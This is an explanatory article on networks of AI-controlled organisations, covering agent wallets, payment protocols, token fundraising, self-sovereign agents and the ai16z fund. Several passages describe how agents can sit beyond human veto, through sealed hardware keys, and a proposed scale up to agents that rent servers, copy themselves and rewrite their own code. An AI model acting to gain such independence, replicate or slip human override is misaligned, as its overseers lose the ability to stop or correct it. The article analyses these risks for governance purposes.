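# Networks of AI-controlled organisations that fund and coordinate with one another

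## What is a network of AI-controlled organisations?

A network of AI-controlled organisations is a group of businesses, funds or projects in which AI systems make the routine decisions, including how to spend money. The members are linked because they invest in or trade with one another, or rely on the same software. The idea became practical only recently. In 2024 and 2025, payment companies such as Stripe and Mastercard, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, began to give AI systems ways to spend money through ordinary payment networks and blockchains, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes.

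### A shop, a fund and a data seller

Suppose one AI agent runs a small shop selling an invoicing program. It answers customers, fixes bugs, sets the price and pays for hosting. A second agent runs a fund, which pays $20,000 for new shares that give it a fifth of the shop. A third agent collects data on software prices and sells it to both for a few cents a query. The shop uses the data to set its price, and the fund uses it to decide what to buy next.

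An AI agent here means an AI system that acts through software tools, such as by sending payments or signing up for services, to pursue a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the field has no agreed definition. OpenAI's wording stresses that an agent works independently for its user, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own use of tools. Most accounts share the idea of a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes as planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. The shop's agent, for example, writes a bug fix, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The planning comes from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different agents run. All three agents in the example could be the same model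 with different instructions. Those instructions can be very loose. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the example of an order to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, which leaves the agent to work out how.

The money and other assets that an organisation or agent can spend make up its treasury. The shop might keep its treasury in a bank account. The fund keeps its own on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and spends from it with a wallet, which is software that holds the secret key controlling the assets. Whoever can use the key can spend the assets, whether that is the agent or a thief. (Some writers use the word more broadly: for *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, a "digital wallet" can also be a stored-value account or a payment credential.)

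The fund raised its money by selling tokens, tradable units on a blockchain that need not carry any legal claim on the fund's treasury. (These are unrelated to the tokens of text that AI models process.) The treasury sits in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and moves assets according to its code. Token holders can also vote through a smart contract to change the fund's rules, which makes the fund a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

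Each agent should also have a principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts and who answers for what it does. The shop's principal is the company that its founder set up and still mostly owns. The fund's principal is harder to name, since the candidates include the token holders and whoever launched it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) allows that another AI system could direct an agent, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts agents among the possible users of agents. Both seem right about who gives the orders, but giving orders is different from answering for them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) keeps the legal principal human or institutional, however many software agents stand in between. If the shop's agent hires another agent to test its code, the tester's principal is still the founder's company.

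### Three kinds of tie

Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. This definition is too broad for organisations that hold money, because funding, trade and shared infrastructure carry different things and leave different traces.

A funding link exists when one organisation invests in, lends to or pays to start another. The funder provides money and later makes a gain or a loss. For example, if a fund buys a $20,000 stake in a shop and the shop fails, the fund loses the $20,000 even if its agent made no mistake after the purchase. When both organisations belong to the network, the stake is a cross-holding.

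Organisations trade information as well as goods. In Gong's sketch of how an agent might buy data, the agent requests a price feed, receives a quote, checks that the seller is on an approved list and the fee is under its spending cap, pays, and files the receipt with its risk report. The data can be wrong even if all of those checks pass. In the example, a bad figure from the data seller would lead the shop to misprice its program and the fund to misvalue the shop, and the two mistakes would agree, which would look like confirmation to anyone comparing them.

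Shared infrastructure means a foundation model, cloud host or payment service that several organisations depend on. The organisations can all fail together even though nothing passes between them. Hadfield and Koh worry that copies of one agent, working inside many firms, will make correlated mistakes that do not average out. For example, if three agents each have a one in a hundred chance of approving a fraudulent invoice on a given day, and their errors are independent, all three will approve one on the same day about once in a million days. If their errors all come from one flaw in a shared model, this will happen about once in a hundred days.

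Risk managers already react alike because they learned from the same textbooks and use the same few software suppliers, according to ESRB (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole). AI would make this existing problem worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it treats correlated behaviour among AI systems as a new danger on the ground that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. The ESRB report's example of dependence on one supplier is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which brought down millions of Windows machines in July 2024 and had nothing to do with AI.

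Contagion is the spread of losses or faults from one organisation to another through the ties between them. A common shock is an event that hits many organisations at once because they depend on the same thing. The difference matters for monitoring a network because share registers and loan books record funding links, and invoices record trade, but these records don't show whether all the firms run on the same model. ESRB makes the same criticism of the traditional stress tests that supervisors run on banks.

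### Owning, overriding and deciding

Legal ownership of an organisation, the power to override it and control of its daily decisions can lie with different parties, though discussions of "autonomous companies" tend to conflate them. The founder owns four fifths of the shop and the fund owns the rest, but the agent makes the daily decisions. The founder can override the agent with her administrator's password. The hosting company, the model provider and the bank can in effect override it too, although none of them owns a share.

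The confusion shows up most often with wallets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists as a misconception the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet gives the agent more control over daily decisions because it can pay without human approval, but an administrator can still shut down the servers. It is also a mistake to assume that owners can always override the agent. Someone who buys a token without voting rights may be able to do nothing except sell it. An override can also come too late, since switching an agent off does not recover money it has already spent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible.

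Humans will probably own the first AI-controlled organisations, with AI running them day to day. For example, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a business and, as its owner, put an AI in charge with the aim of doubling revenue.

*AI is the Strategy* (2025) places businesses on a scale from human-driven firms to an "autonomous business model" in which people keep only high-level oversight. Between them are firms where AI only advises, then firms where AI acts under supervision. The table starts with firms where AI only advises and adds one step beyond the autonomous business model.

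| Type of organisation | Who decides from day to day | Who can override | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run firm using AI tools | People, with advice from AI | Managers, as a matter of routine | Founder or shareholders |
| AI acting under supervision | AI agents, within goals that people set | People, when something looks wrong | Founder or shareholders |
| Autonomous business | AI agents | People, rarely, on strategy | Founder, shareholders or token holders |
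| Organisation with no living or active principal | AI agents | Perhaps only the host, the model provider or the bank | A dead or absent owner, or token holders who no longer vote |

An organisation counts as AI-controlled here once agents make its routine decisions and spend money without a person approving each payment, a point partway through the second row. *SoK* uses the same criterion for what it calls autonomous financial agents, so it excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm a trade and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

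A shop could end up in the bottom row without anyone planning it. The founder dies, customers keep paying, and the AI agent keeps paying for hosting. Someone could also set up such a shop deliberately. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) cites the legal scholar LoPucki's finding that company law in several jurisdictions already leaves room for a firm run by an algorithm, and the law professor Florian Möslein's view that DAOs can operate with no human intervention. Möslein's view needs qualifying, since the servers on which an AI agent runs still belong to someone. The host could switch off the ownerless shop, but has no reason to look into it as long as the bills are paid on time.

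### Why the network is a different object from its members

A network can escape supervision while every organisation in it is still in the upper rows of that table. For example, if the shop does not need the fund's $20,000 yet, its agent might spend the money on new tokens from the fund. The fund then has its cash back and records a $20,000 stake in the shop, and the shop records $20,000 of tokens. Together they report $40,000 of new assets, though no money has come in from outside.

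The founder's accounts show her idle cash in a sensible investment, and the fund's token holders see a stake in a promising shop. Only someone with both sets of books can see the circle, and in a network of forty organisations it might run through a dozen. Tomašev and colleagues point out more generally that there may be no single party with access to the full state of such a system, because many different people and companies control its agents.

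Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for it. They also argue that failures in systems of many agents cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance must address the system too. A regulator could have a complete list of responsible owners and still find that nobody on it was responsible for noticing the circle. How bad this is depends on the setting, which Reid and colleagues classify by how much governance the agents share. If one company owns the shop, the fund and the data seller, it can inspect and stop all three. If they have separate owners but trade on one marketplace, they are bound by its rules. On the open internet, no central party has the authority to order them all to shut down.

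Like any market economy, such a network has no central planner, and that is not a defect in itself. But ordinary markets rely on institutions that people built over a long time, such as company registers, courts and bank supervisors, and those institutions depend on being able to identify businesses. Hadfield and Koh note that equivalent systems of identity and registration for AI agents do not yet exist.

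### What would make a failure systemic

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in finance than in writing on AI, where it often refers to any large or spreading loss. The standard definition in finance is in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board prepared for the G20 governments during the global financial crisis. Under this definition, a systemic event is a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, which produces goods and services and employs people. A fall in asset prices would qualify if it weakened the banks holding those assets and they cut their lending, but not if it only made investors poorer.

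Under the guidance, an institution's importance depends on its size, whether others could replace the service it provides, and its connections to the rest of the system. The invoicing shop rates close to zero on all three. Two other points in the guidance fit agent networks better. First, institutions too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they fall into distress at the same time, and a shared model makes this more likely. Second, every institution has an incentive to manage its own risks and returns, but not necessarily the effect of its risk-taking on everyone else. An agent instructed to maximise one treasury has only that incentive.

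*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines systemic risk more broadly than finance does, as a risk that emerges from the interaction of more than one agent and damages all or large parts of the system. A crash that wiped out every agent-run fund would count even if the only losers were speculators, though it would not under the finance definition. The finance definition is the better guide to how much the public should worry, so it makes sense to call the speculators' crash "network-wide" and keep "systemic" for a failure that interrupts something outsiders need. For example, if a hundred thousand small firms sent their bills through agent-run shops, and those shops all stopped in the same week because one model provider had withdrawn a model, the firms would soon have trouble paying their staff.

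Whether a crash inside the network reaches the human economy depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call permeability, the extent to which an economy of AI agents and the human economy affect each other. They expect permeability to be high by default, because it results from many separate choices and no single actor controls it.

### How much of this exists

No full network of this kind exists yet, but most of its parts do, in early or partial form. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another by design, and that most of the AI-agent startups they knew of supplied agents with tightly limited tasks. Gong cites evidence that many entries in public registries of agents are placeholders with no active agent behind them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), which examined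 investment agents on blockchains, concluded that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300 and a computer but earned nothing in 72 hours. This was a short trial of agents working alone, so it is weak evidence of what a better-equipped organisation could do over a year.

The evidence for claims about the network as a whole is therefore less direct. It comes from simulations in which agents trade or set prices, from economic theory, and from analogies with banks and high-speed trading. The analogies need the most caution. Banks are prone to runs largely because they lend out for years money that depositors can withdraw at any time. An agent-run software shop with no debts cannot suffer a run, but an agent-run fund could if it promised to repay its token holders at any time.

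## How can an AI agent own money, invest it and raise it?

An AI agent cannot legally own money, because legal systems do not recognise software as an independent legal actor, according to Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. An agent can still control money, in the sense that it can make payments, but who else can stop those payments varies.

### Cards, wallets and sealed hardware

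The simplest arrangement uses an ordinary bank. The company behind the invoicing shop opens an account, the bank checks who the founder is, and the founder gives the agent a virtual card with limits, say $50 per payment and $500 a month. The agent sends the card details to a seller, whose payment company asks the bank to approve the charge. The founder can freeze the card at any moment, and the bank can decline a payment that looks wrong. The founder can often get money back by disputing a charge afterwards.

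A blockchain wallet works without a bank, and Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse a final payment. The founder could generate a key, put one copy on the agent's server and keep another. Either party could then spend everything without the other being able to veto it, so this arrangement is much weaker than joint control. If a fraudster tricks the agent into signing away $5,000, the founder can't use her copy to recover it. She can only move the rest of the money before the agent signs again.

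A smart-contract account gives the founder a real veto over the agent's larger payments. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents and blockchains interact, describes accounts in which code determines which payments are valid. The founder keeps a master key and gives the agent a lesser one that expires in a week and can spend at most $200 a day. A larger payment fails even if someone has persuaded the agent to make it, and the founder can cancel the lesser key early. Payments under the limit go through without her approval. The protection also depends on the code. The survey cites a security analysis of two Ethereum standards for such accounts, which found that using them together allows attacks that neither allows alone.

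A large model usually runs on a rented server, so the agent's key may end up on someone else's machine. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes splitting the key among several servers that each run a copy of the agent, so that a thief who breaks into one cannot sign anything. A reply to the post suggests a cheaper method: leaving the key with a cloud provider's key service, which signs the agent's requests only if they meet the user's rules. The cloud provider can then stop payments as well.

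The arrangement that goes furthest towards excluding people uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), sealed hardware that shields a program from the machine's own operator and can prove which code it runs. The developer publishes the agent's code and loads it into the hardware. The program generates its key inside, so no person ever sees it, and publishes the matching address. The hardware then issues a signed statement that identifies the code, and investors can compare this with the published version before they send money. (The forum post has the user create the key and store it in the hardware, in which case she may still have a copy.)

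Nobody outside the hardware can now sign or veto a payment, unless the code gives them that power. The host can still switch off the machine, which stops future payments but strands the money. To keep the money accessible, the developer needs a backup of the key, and whoever controls the backup can spend the funds. If the agent holds USDC, a stablecoin (a token meant to stay worth one dollar), the issuer, Circle, can freeze the address.

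The hardware's proof identifies the code but does not show that the code makes sensible decisions. If the program queries a foundation model on another company's servers, the proof does not cover that model.

More sophisticated cryptography still leaves the host with power over the agent. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) derived a tiny neural network's weights from the agent's private key, so that the blockchain would reject actions from any substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Suzuki notes that the operator of the single machine holding the key could still have halted or seized the agent.

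### One payment between two agents

Suppose the shop's agent needs someone to test a new version of its program. On Virtuals, a platform where people launch AI agents and trade tokens in them, agents can buy services from one another through the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent — Episode 4* (2026), a developer's account of using it, lists five phases: request, negotiation, transaction, evaluation and completion. (The developer ran into errors in every one.)

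The shop's agent first has to find a tester, and it can search a registry for one. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registries that record agents' identity, their reputation and outside checks on their work. The reputation record matters more than the identity entry, which links to a description of what the agent can do and so amounts to an advertisement. These arrangements are still new. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached their final form.

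The two agents then agree on terms, such as a test report within 24 hours for 40 USDC, and on an evaluator, a third party that will judge the report. The remaining steps follow a public standard, ERC-8183. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, Virtuals had been running ACP as an internal system and approached the Ethereum Foundation to turn it into a neutral one.

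Under *ERC-8183*, a draft by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), the shop's agent opens a job and pays the 40 USDC into a smart contract, which holds it in escrow so that neither side can take it. The tester then submits its report. If the evaluator approves the report, the contract pays the tester. If the evaluator rejects it or the deadline passes, the shop gets its money back. The shop itself can reject the job only before funding it. Dwellir's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce Explained* points out that the job names its evaluator from the start, so both sides know who will judge the work before any money moves.

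This protects the two agents from each other by making both depend on the evaluator. Even a satisfied client cannot release the money. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread questioned that choice because it makes the most common case, where nobody disagrees, slower and less private. Another post in the thread discusses an evaluator that marked a job complete despite having too little confidence to judge it, because the standard offers no way to abstain. The standard also offers no way to appeal a bad verdict. Ethernal's *The Commerce Layer* says the standard deliberately omits price negotiation, arbitration and disputes to stay small.

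The evaluator may also have the wrong incentives. Virtuals runs a $1 million monthly programme for agents that earn revenue, and Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* warns that this makes simulated trade profitable. If one person controlled the shop, the tester and the evaluator, that person could pass the same 40 USDC between them repeatedly, adding a successful job to the tester's public record each time.

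### Paying per request with x402

Escrow and an evaluator are too cumbersome for a two-cent purchase. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase started, handles such purchases inside an ordinary web request. The shop's agent requests a price figure from the data seller's server. The server sends back its payment terms with "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was almost unused before. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer two cents of USDC. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the server sends the data. Cloudflare, which includes x402 in its developer tools, explains in its documentation that the facilitator never holds the money. Nobody else holds it either, so a buyer who receives a wrong figure has already paid for it.

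In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched an x402 Foundation to govern the protocol, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The stated aim is to support cards as well as stablecoins.

According to the cryptocurrency exchange LCX, x402's homepage in July 2026 showed about 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days, between about 94,000 buyers and 22,000 sellers. Merit Systems' *x402* (2026), which draws on the tracking site x402scan, put the all-time total at 191.5 million payments and $52.1 million on 11 July.

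Genuine trade is much smaller than this. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. They traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the money went after it reached the sellers. In 21% of payments, the money returned to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets in the same linked group. Some of that 64% may be genuine, since a linked group could be a company that manages its customers' wallets, but it is not evidence of independent buyers.

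The payments totalled $44.1 million. Ling and colleagues could trace about $188,000 of this to services they could identify from the protocol's catalogue, and they put independent trade at no more than $20.3 million. The data are not enough to narrow the gap between these figures. Inflating the number of payments costs little because facilitators cover the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

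Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a data company's analysis of August 2026, reports a far larger total because it counts every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, including many unrelated payments. A single contract for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the dollars. Two repetitive flows made up 83% of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. The rest came to about 2.2 million payments a month across thousands of buyers and sellers. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 that month. Bitquery has to infer which payments came from agents, because a blockchain records which wallet paid but not whether an AI made the payment.

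### Proving permission with AP2

An x402 payment shows that someone signed with the right key, but not that the founder wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, handles permission mainly through mandates, which are signed digital records that reveal any later tampering. According to the AP2 documentation, an open mandate sets out what the user will allow, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

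For example, the founder signs an open mandate that lets the agent spend up to $300 from a particular card on software testing. When the agent has chosen a tester, closed mandates fix the exact order and sum. The merchant receives the record of the order, and the payment companies the record of the payment. If a dispute follows, they can compare what the founder allowed with what the agent bought. They may still disagree about who should bear the loss, and the open mandate covers a useless test as well as a good one.

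Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that this happened in April 2026 and that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 alongside a related framework from Mastercard. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced a new version of AP2 that allows purchases with no human present. AP2 can work with x402 as well as with cards.

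EMVCo, the card industry's technical body for chip card standards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let card companies look up what the consumer authorised. AP2's documentation and Google's announcement give no usage figures, and card payments are not recorded on a public ledger where outsiders could count them.

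### Four ways to fund another agent

This kind of escrow suits purchases better than investments. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread gives the example of a yield strategy, in which the provider opens a financial position now and closes it later, so there is no single delivery to check. An agent can fund another agent in four main ways. The table shows what happens to $1,000 in each.

| Route | Where the $1,000 goes | What can come back |
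|---|---|---|
| Buying another agent's token | To whoever sells the token, or to the contract that issues it | The price at which the buyer later sells the token |
| Joining a pooled fund | Into the fund's treasury, in exchange for fund tokens | A share of the treasury after fees, or the sale price of the fund tokens |
| Lending | To the borrower | The $1,000 plus interest, or the collateral |
| Giving start-up money to a new agent | To the new agent's wallet and its hosting company | Whatever share of its income the new agent's code pays out, possibly nothing |

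Buying a token often gives the agent behind it no money. When the fund in the earlier example paid $20,000 for new shares, the shop received the money. If the fund buys tokens from an existing holder instead, the holder receives the money, and the shop gains only if it has kept some of its own tokens and the purchase raises their price.

In a pooled fund, investors' money goes into a treasury that an agent can invest. ai16z, launched in 2024, was a fund of this kind. Suppose a hundred investors put in $1,000 each, the fund grows from $100,000 to $130,000, and its manager takes a fifth of the gain. After the $6,000 fee, each investor's share is $1,240. Investors can collect that from the fund only if it sells its holdings and pays out, or lets them redeem their tokens. Otherwise they have to find someone to buy the tokens.

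Blockchain lending contracts usually demand collateral worth more than the loan, because a lender that cannot identify the borrower cannot sue it. The shop's agent might have to lock up $15,000 of tokens to borrow $10,000. If the tokens fall to, for example, $12,000, the contract sells enough of them to repay the lender. Only agents that already have assets can borrow on these terms. An agent with a good plan but no assets needs its principal to sign for an ordinary loan, or else has to raise money by selling tokens.

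Software can raise start-up money without an AI model. Suzuki describes an Ethereum smart contract, built earlier by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, that sold digital artworks to pay for copies of itself. Human purchases determined which copies counted as fittest.

### Raising money on a bonding curve

An agent that issues its own token needs a price for it before any market exists. A bonding curve is a formula in a smart contract that sets this price and raises it as people buy. The contract sells new tokens to anyone and buys them back at prices set by the same formula.

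Suppose the price in dollars is one thousandth of the number of tokens sold so far. The first token costs almost nothing, the 1,000th costs $1 and the 2,000th costs $2. An early buyer pays $500 for the first 1,000 tokens, an average of 50 cents each. A later buyer pays $1,500 for the next 1,000, an average of $1.50 each. The contract now holds $2,000. At the latest price of $2, the 2,000 tokens appear to be worth $4,000, twice the money available to pay for them.

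Now the early buyer sells. The price falls back along the curve from $2 to $1, and the contract pays the early buyer $1,500, a profit of $1,000. Only $500 remains for the later buyer's 1,000 tokens, a loss of $1,000. The early buyer's profit came entirely from the later buyer, and the shop's sales of its invoicing program did not affect either result.

In this plain version the shop has also raised nothing, because the contract keeps the buyers' money to pay sellers. A launch platform can direct some of it to the agent by passing on part of the proceeds, setting aside tokens for the agent to sell, or charging a fee on trades. A 1% fee on the three trades above, which total $3,500, would bring the shop $35. With such fees, the agent earns more from a token that people trade often than from one they buy and keep. Many platforms close the curve once it has taken in a set amount and move the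 money into a pool on an ordinary token exchange.

### Many tokens, one currency

Virtuals has priced its agents' tokens in VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, so the dollar values of otherwise unrelated agents' tokens all depend on VIRTUAL's price. If a token costs half a VIRTUAL and one VIRTUAL costs $1, the token is worth 50 cents. If VIRTUAL then falls to 40 cents, the token is worth 20 cents, although nothing has happened to the agent.

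The token's dollar price may recover if the agent has dollar income that makes the token worth more than 20 cents, because buyers may then bid up its price in VIRTUAL. But the pool of VIRTUAL that holders sell into has also lost 60% of its dollar value, so a fund that needs dollars quickly will get fewer for its tokens.

Spreading money across many agents' tokens only partly reduces risk, because they are all exposed to VIRTUAL's price. Suppose that, over a year, the standard deviation is 80% for each token's price in VIRTUAL and 60% for VIRTUAL's price in dollars, and that all these movements are independent. A single token then has a standard deviation of about 100% in dollars, the square root of 0.8² + 0.6². For an equal mix of 40 tokens, the figure is about 61%. The tokens' separate movements mostly cancel out, but adding more tokens cannot bring the figure below VIRTUAL's own 60%.

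Agents may also be exposed through their income. *What Is Virtuals ACP?* (2026), a guide from the trading site DEXTools, lists possible uses for VIRTUAL, including as a base currency for some dealings between agents. If agents earn and save in VIRTUAL, their revenue and treasuries fall in value together with their tokens.

### What a token holder can claim

Shareholders in a company have rights that a court will enforce, such as a vote and a part of whatever remains after creditors are paid if the company closes. A token gives its holder only what its code or an accompanying contract provides, which may be no more than the ability to transfer it. The treasury is often held at a separate address that the token's contract cannot control. If an agent has $1 million in its treasury and a million tokens in circulation, but holders have no way to exchange each token for a dollar from the treasury,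 the token can trade at 40 cents indefinitely.

Some DAOs give holders a right to redeem. The holder destroys a token, and the contract pays out a proportionate share of the treasury. If tokens traded at 40 cents per dollar of treasury assets, traders would buy and redeem them until the gap closed. This works without a court, but it reaches only the assets that the contract controls. An agent with authority to move money to an outside wallet can leave holders with nothing to redeem. A treasury full of other agents' thinly traded tokens may also be worth much less than its stated value when holders try to sell what they have redeemed.

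Voting rights have a similar weakness, because a vote is only advisory when the result goes to a few people who hold the keys to the treasury. The vote is binding if the smart contract carries out the result automatically.

Someone can also buy a whole agent. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed standard, ERC-7857, that represents an agent as a unique token that can carry the agent's encrypted model settings. A buyer would still need to find out who else has a copy of the agent's wallet key.

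### The self-sovereign agent and its offspring

Qu and colleagues discuss what these arrangements could lead to, a "self-sovereign agent". They define this as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without ongoing human involvement. They include only agents that pursue an overall goal set by their developers, such as earning steady revenue, and do not rewrite it.

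One classification has four levels of AI agent. At level 1, a tool-assisted agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. At level 2, an economically self-sustained agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least what it costs to run, but it still depends on one host. At level 3, the agent can rent other servers and start copies of itself on them, so the line of copies can outlast any single machine. At level 4, the agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code when markets or platform rules change.

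Level 2 combines earning money with controlling it, but an agent can do one without the other. If the shop's agent makes a profit but spends it through the founder's card, it meets the financial test without controlling any funds of its own. Agents do not have to be self-sovereign to form a network of funding links. A level 1 agent with a company's money and broad instructions can buy tokens, make loans or pay for new agents.

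Qu and colleagues argue that fully self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility because wallets, cloud hosting that accepts cryptocurrency and paid online work already exist. But they also write that most wallet-holding agents so far have relied on a single source of income, typically the sale of meme coins (tokens whose appeal is mainly a joke or a fashion). This gives some reason for doubt, because an agent funded by meme coins depends on speculators.

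When an agent does pay to start copies of itself, someone has to decide who keeps the copies' earnings. Qu and colleagues set out three ways to divide the money:

- With independent wallets, each copy controls its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer receives nothing and loses control.
- With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw on one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can profit from all of them, and can also stop them by withdrawing the money.
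- With two wallets, or the "taxation" model, each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet that it shares with the developer. If the threshold were $1,000 and the rate 30%, a copy with $1,600 would pay over $180.

They expect the shared and two-wallet models to appear first, because developers make money from them. The shared wallet is also the most fragile, since one stolen key would empty every copy's treasury at once.

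None of the three arrangements makes the parent agent an investor with its own stake in its offspring. Under independent wallets, the start-up money it gives its offspring is a gift, and under taxation, the surplus goes to the wallet shared with the developer. To earn a return, the parent would have to take tokens in its offspring or lend to them, which would expose its treasury to their failures.

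## Have AI agents already funded one another?

As early as 2016, software with no AI held the money of a large venture fund. The fund, called The DAO, was a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In April and May of that year it sold tokens to more than 18,000 people and took in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. Anyone could propose a project, token holders would vote on it, and the contract would send the money. The fund had no employees, though a few volunteers checked who was behind each proposal.

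In June 2016, before the fund had backed any projects, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from it. A token holder who disagreed with the others could split off and withdraw a share of the money. The contract sent the ether before lowering the holder's recorded balance, so the attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance was updated. Someone entitled to 100 ether could make the request 30 times and leave with 3,000.

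The stolen ether went into an offshoot of the fund with the same rules, including a delay of about four weeks before anyone could move it out, which gave people time to argue about what to do. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved The DAO's ether to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. The objectors kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. The new software undid a supposedly final payment, but The DAO had held about a seventh of all the ether in existence, so a small fund could hardly expect the whole network to do the same for it.

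People made The DAO's investment decisions by voting. The funds that appeared in late 2024 promised that an AI would make them.

### ai16z and its treasury of gifts

The trend began with Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large social media following. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and its fame raised the price of a meme coin called GOAT. Many people believed that the bot had created or traded the coin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that no AI had done either, and that the bot's owner, Andy Ayrey, controlled its money. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* pointed out that even if Ayrey was leaving the bot alone, outsiders had no credible way to check.

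ai16z followed on 24 October 2024. Its name parodied Andreessen's firm, a16z, which had no part in it. A developer called Shaw Walters created the fund on Daos.fun, a website where people could raise money for a fund by selling tokens. The launch statement from ai16z (2024), signed by "Marc AIndreessen" as "Founding AI", promised capital for promising projects and "a high degree of autonomy" from the early stages. Token holders would offer investment tips, and the agent would give more weight to people whose earlier tips had worked out.

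Three days later, however, the developers said they were running the agents on test servers and their own machines, according to ai16z's *X Space Notes*. Trading would start with simulated orders and move to real money later.

The notes also describe a funding link that the developers intended. ai16z held a large stake in the token of DegenAI, a trading agent that Walters had built from the same code. The fund would spend its 1% management fee and its share of profits on more DegenAI tokens. Anyone who bought ai16z's token was therefore also heavily exposed to a second agent with the same creator and the same bugs.

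That bet was expensive. The fund held about $1 million of assets, mostly DegenAI, when its own tokens briefly reached a total value of $96.6 million, as The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported. Buyers at the peak paid about $97 for each dollar in the treasury. (Protos gave $96 million as the value of the fund's assets, which seems to confuse the two.)

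The treasury then grew quickly, from about $75,000 initially raised to $26.5 million around the start of 2025. *This AI-run VC firm is up 17x since Nov*, an otherwise enthusiastic article in the cryptocurrency newsletter Milk Road, concluded that most of this growth came from new tokens rather than an AI's trading. Projects that used Eliza, Walters's free software for building agents, gave the fund 5–10% of their new tokens, and the team launched some tokens itself.

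These gifts made ai16z part-owner of many agents it had not funded. A venture fund gives a startup cash in return for shares, but ai16z paid nothing for the tokens, and the projects could have used Eliza without giving anything.

The gifts were also a poor source of income. The launch guidelines recommended a "tribute" of 10% of a project's tokens, but Sumanov pointed out in *Proposal for the ai16z token design* that nothing enforced it. He suggested a register of trusted agents whose members would have to give the 10% and could not deal with agents outside it. *chat_2024-12-22*, a summary of the partners' online discussion, records an acknowledgement that the treasury could not easily use the donated tokens or turn them into money.

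In November 2024, unknown developers launched a token named after Eliza and sent 70 million of the tokens to ai16z's treasury. Three days later, Walters endorsed a rival Eliza token on social media, from a team he had been working with. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* (2024) reported that the first token fell within hours from a peak of 9.15 cents to 3.2 cents. At those prices, the value of the treasury's gift would have dropped from $6.4 million to $2.2 million. Walters said he had meant no harm and arranged for holders of the first token to receive 10% of the second. The loss in value followed a post by the fund's founder, and no trading agent was involved.

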